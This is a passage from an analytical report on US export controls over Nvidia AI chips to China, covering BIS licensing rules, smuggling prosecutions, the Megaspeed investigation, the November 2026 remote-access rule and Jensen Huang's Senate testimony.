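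The rule also partly covers the indirect route, in which the PLA uses a model that a company trained on American chips. If the buyer rents out computing power, the exporter must verify that the buyer won't transfer models trained on the chips to undisclosed users without BIS's agreement. The buyer also may not give barred parties remote access to those models. Read literally, this would stop Alibaba from publishing a model trained on licensed H200s for anyone to download. But the condition applies only to companies that rent out computing power, and it would be very hard to enforce. Inspectors couldn't tell from a finished model which chips trained it, so a company with both licensed and smuggled chips could claim to have used whichever suited its purposes.

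BIS says it will routinely confirm the certifications "using any methods it deems appropriate". It has few methods in China, because American officials can't inspect a data center there without the Chinese government's consent. If they got in, they could count the chips and compare the serial numbers with Nvidia's records, but they would learn less about who uses the chips. A cloud company knows who pays for an account and how many chips the customer rents, but the customer may be a front for somebody else. Even an honest cloud company can't easily tell whether a customer's airflow simulation is for an airliner or a missile.

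The certifications give American exporters a reason to question buyers, since a false statement to BIS can lead to prosecution. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* warns companies of this "certification risk". But the risk falls on the exporter, who may not know what a buyer is doing. The main penalty for a Chinese buyer is losing future American chips, which matters less while China's government is limiting imports of them.

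BIS expected the rule to add 100 license applications and 28.3 hours of paperwork a year, or about 17 minutes per application. That estimate probably covers only filling in the form, but the risk ratings in the licensing records are uniformly low, which raises doubts about the screening.

### What prosecutors have proved about smuggling

The Justice Department announced its best-known chip-smuggling case on December 8, 2025, the same day Trump announced the H200 sales. In the department's *US authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*, Nicholas Ganjei, the US attorney in Houston, called the chips "the building blocks of AI superiority" and "integral to modern military applications".

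Warren used both phrases in her first question to Rudd, and he agreed with them. The phrases came from a press release by another part of the same administration, in which a prosecutor explained why a case mattered, and no court had to decide whether they were true.

The smuggling itself is better established. Alan Hao Hsu and his Houston company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports. Between October 2024 and May 2025 they exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, according to MLex's summary of the announcement (2025), and received $50 million in wire transfers from China. $160 million would buy around 6,000 chips at about $27,000 each. Fewer reached China, because the total includes failed attempts, and the government seized more than $50 million worth of Nvidia technology and cash.

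Prosecutors also charged two businessmen, Gong and Yuan, who were in custody when the department announced the case. Prosecutors alleged that the network replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand, according to the Taipei Times. One of the two men is accused in court filings of discussing a cover story after authorities detained some of the hardware. Texas Scorecard's *Feds Uncover Houston Operation Moving Advanced AI Technology to China* reports that Hsu and Gong each faced up to 10 years in prison and Yuan up to 20. Hsu's guilty plea doesn't prove the charges against Gong and Yuan.

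The March 2026 charges over Super Micro servers involved a larger sum, about $510 million. If a server with eight chips cost $300,000, that sum would cover some 1,700 servers, or about 14,000 chips. But the charges, which were for conspiracy, are only allegations.

Neither case shows that the PLA received the chips. Smugglers sell to whoever pays, and Chinese companies want far more chips than the military has openly requested. The Houston case does prove that people could spend months buying thousands of restricted chips in the United States and trying to send them to China before anyone stopped them.

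### The Megaspeed investigation

Megaspeed, a Singapore company, was one of Nvidia's large customers in Southeast Asia and rented computing power to Chinese companies from data centers in Malaysia and elsewhere. Alice Huang, an executive, reportedly helped arrange $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026).

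US officials suspect Megaspeed of moving some chips from Malaysia to China, which is different from renting them to a Chinese company while they stay in Malaysia. The Commerce Department began investigating in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, according to a government statement in ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). In June, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and American agents and Singapore police inspected Megaspeed's sites and interviewed Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. Singapore has been looking into possible false declarations about servers sent through the country to Malaysia.

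The most specific public evidence comes from journalists. The New York Times found that nearly 400 servers with restricted Nvidia chips had ended up at three companies in China linked to Alice Huang (The Straits Times, *Restricted Nvidia chips found at firms in China linked to Alice Huang*, 2026). At eight chips per server, that would be about 3,200 chips. Bloomberg separately traced a rack of newer GB300 chips at a Chinese data center to the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte (Bonifacic, *Restricted NVIDIA chips were installed at a Chinese data center*, 2026).

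This is good evidence that restricted chips reached China, but weaker evidence that Megaspeed sent them, because a server can pass through several owners and a link to Alice Huang does not establish a link to the company she worked for. On November 23, 2026, BIS put Megaspeed and six related companies on the Entity List. It cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not say any had happened, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026). Megaspeed says its business was lawful and that Alice Huang left in August 2025. The criminal investigation was still open in early December.

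BIS may have been slow to act. It listed Megaspeed 17 months after the inspection in Singapore, and a week after Trump suggested that Lutnick may have held back to avoid a "blow up" in relations with China. The delay could have a more ordinary reason, since officials sometimes avoid public steps that might disturb a criminal investigation.

### How many chips smugglers have moved

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, but one way to estimate the number is to add up the known cases. The Houston and Super Micro cases and the servers found by The New York Times total roughly 23,000 chips, on the assumptions above. This total includes failed attempts and unproven charges, and it could count some chips twice. But it leaves out undetected smuggling, so the real number is probably higher.

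Other estimates try to account for undiscovered cases. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The Financial Times used sales contracts, company filings and interviews to find that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had reached China in three months of 2025. Its figure is a minimum because reporters can miss deals, but they can also count deliveries that sellers falsely claim to have made.

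The uncertainty about smuggling matters much more for China's total computing power than for the PLA's direct purchases. At 10,000 chips a year, smuggling would be very small compared with the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong, but at several hundred thousand it would be of similar size. The largest PLA contract in WireScreen's records, for a cluster of at most about 3,800 AI chips, would take less than 3% of the middle smuggling estimate and well under half of the lowest. Controls could therefore stop most smuggling and still leave enough chips for the military's known orders, if the military was willing to outbid other customers.

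Some chips may first reach Chinese-owned companies through legal sales. CBS News found that Nvidia was selling advanced chips to at least two Chinese-owned companies in California, and that some of these companies had leased or sold chips to others in Southeast Asia, according to ChinaTechNews.com (2026). A sale between companies inside the United States generally isn't an export, so BIS gets no license application to review. The companies may not have broken any law, but their deals make the chips harder to track.

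### Remote access and the November 2026 rule

BIS's power over services is less clear than its power over goods that cross borders. For years, a Chinese company that couldn't import a chip could often rent the same chip in another country. In November 2026, BIS tried to stop this by controlling the chips that go into foreign data centers.

Under the new rule, a seller needs a license if it knows that a data center will provide "significant" computing to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. The data center can be anywhere in the world, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule's main purpose is to reach data centers in third countries, though Johnson describes it as covering those in embargoed countries. The rule also applies when a data center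 takes on Chinese customers after the original sale.

"Significant" means more than 12 million points of total processing performance in a single data center, or in several networked to operate as one. An H200 scores 15,840, so the threshold is about 757 H200s, or around 200 B300s.

The threshold is low by the standards of the largest AI companies. A developer with 757 H200s would need more than 50 years for a training run the size of Grok 4's, again assuming that the chips achieve 40% of their listed speed. But the same chips could finish a run the size of DeepSeek-V3's in about four months. And if unconnected data centers count separately, a developer could rent several hundred chips from each for different projects.

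The PLA's known orders are far smaller. The 16 H200s that Northwestern Polytechnical University's cybersecurity school rented in January use about 2% of the allowance. A foreign data center could rent that many to a Chinese customer without crossing the threshold, unless its other Chinese customers had already used up most of the allowance. Other rules may forbid the data center to serve military users, but it would first have to recognize them. So the rule does more to hinder the training of large models, which the PLA might later adopt, than the small jobs the PLA is known to do itself.

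Commercial recommender systems, which choose the videos or advertisements people see, are also exempt. Data centers that use the exemption have to report to BIS and check their customers. The exemption spares a lot of harmless business, but the same chips can do other work, so BIS would have to know what each customer was running.

The rule also requires licenses to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS considers more likely than most countries to be transit points for chips going to China. American companies with data centers there are exempt, but the exporter must report the shipments.

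The rule most likely took effect on November 19, the day it appeared in the Federal Register, because BIS normally puts its rules into force by publishing them there. Morrison Foerster and EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) both give that date. However, the Associated Press story on ABC News reports that BIS issued the rule on November 16 and that it took effect immediately, and the press release by BIS (2026) is dated November 15.

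Data centers that were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. Those that don't "face future export restrictions". BIS can't easily take back chips already in Malaysia, so its main threat is to cut off the next shipment. That should worry cloud companies that want to grow more than it worries those that already have all the chips they need.

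BIS now calls AI chips "super intelligence" chips, though the term usually means AI far more capable than people. The rule covers the same parts of the control list as before, including chips much older than the H200.

BIS gave military programs, weapons development and cyber operations among its reasons for the rule, as EconoTimes reports. Beijing called it "economic coercion".

### What Huang admitted to the Senate

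Huang said in 2025 that there was no evidence of AI chips being diverted. On December 3, 2026, he told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it", according to *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026). The admission is somewhat more credible because it weakens his own case for lighter controls. But he gave no numbers or names, and anyone who read the news that month could have reached the same view.

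Huang blamed a "very complicated" supply chain. Nvidia sells chips to computer makers, which put them in servers and sell the servers to data centers and cloud companies, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026). Nvidia therefore may not deal directly with the final owner. But it did visit Megaspeed. Huang testified that staff there seemed reluctant to let Nvidia look inside some boxes, and that Nvidia's general counsel then stopped sales.

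He denied that Nvidia had broken the rules and said he believed it had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them. The denial is hard to disprove because it depends on what people at Nvidia believed, and it could be true even if the company had sold many chips to smugglers.

Huang's written statements became more careful during the week. On December 1 he told House investigators that Megaspeed "did not divert chips to China, to the best of my knowledge". Two days later his Senate statement said only that he "did not believe" it was diverting chips there. Hanson (2026), in *Jensen Huang shifts Megaspeed defense ahead of Senate testimony*, compared the two statements and found that he had also removed a sentence saying he believed Nvidia had complied with all export control laws. These changes don't show that he had learned of a violation, since lawyers may have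 advised them simply because the investigation was still open.

Warren told him at the hearing that his earlier claim about diversion had been false. "It was not a lie," he replied. *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that a Republican senator has demanded the Commerce Department's letters to Nvidia. The letters would be better evidence than Huang's memory because they would show what the government told Nvidia about Megaspeed and when.

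### Location checks, inspectors and bans

Huang conceded in his Senate statement that "no company alone can stop smuggling". Three days earlier, Nvidia had announced that it would require non-U.S. cloud companies that specialize in renting out AI chips to use Fleet Intelligence, which verifies a chip's identity and location. According to Nvidia, the tool covered more than 100,000 chips. That is a small part of what the company has sold.

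One way to check a chip's location is to time its reply to a server in a known place. The reply requires a secret key stored inside the chip, so no other chip can send it. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if the reply comes back within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometers away. Network delays can make the chip seem farther away than it is, but never closer. This is precise enough to confirm that a chip in Singapore hasn't moved to Shanghai.

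There are several objections:

- An owner can disconnect the chip. Its silence would alert Nvidia, but by then it might be in China, where nobody can recover it.
- Older chips may lack the necessary features, and a smuggler would naturally prefer those.
- The Chinese government's objections to tracking features could put off legal buyers.
- A chip can stay exactly where it should be while the wrong person uses it over a network.

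The last objection is the most serious for licensed sales to China. If Alibaba bought H200s and kept them in its own building as promised, a location check would confirm where the chips were but not whether an arms company was renting them.

More inspectors would help with some of this. They could visit a data center in Malaysia, open the boxes that Megaspeed didn't want Nvidia to open, and trace a suspicious invoice to its source. The staff losses that Warren complained about may help explain why cases move slowly. But extra staff wouldn't give BIS access to Chinese data centers, and training people to understand both servers and shell companies would take time. Staffing may not be the only problem, either, since agents had visited Megaspeed's sites long before BIS restricted the company. If Lutnick did delay to protect relations with China, more agents would have given him the evidence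 sooner without removing his reason to delay.

Karishma Vaswani, a Bloomberg columnist writing in the Taipei Times, recommends stronger audits and common rules with Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, where much of the chip supply chain is located. Common rules would make it harder to buy the same equipment from a country with looser controls, but they could not be enforced inside China either.

Tim Scott, who chairs the Banking Committee, would rather block the chips completely. "If advanced chips are going to China, that door must be slammed shut," he said at the hearing (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). But the Houston smugglers sent H100s and H200s while the United States was refusing to license them for China, so a ban doesn't stop smuggling and may even encourage it by raising the chips' price.

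Violations are easier to recognize under a ban than under licensing. Before February 2026, an H200 in a Chinese laboratory was almost certainly there illegally. Now it could have been smuggled, resold by a licensed company, or held legally under a license. An investigator would need the serial number to tell, and the laboratory's purchasing notice is unlikely to include it. BIS could help by requiring licensed buyers to report regularly on where each chip is and who uses it. Buyers could still lie, but a false report would give BIS a reason to refuse their next license.
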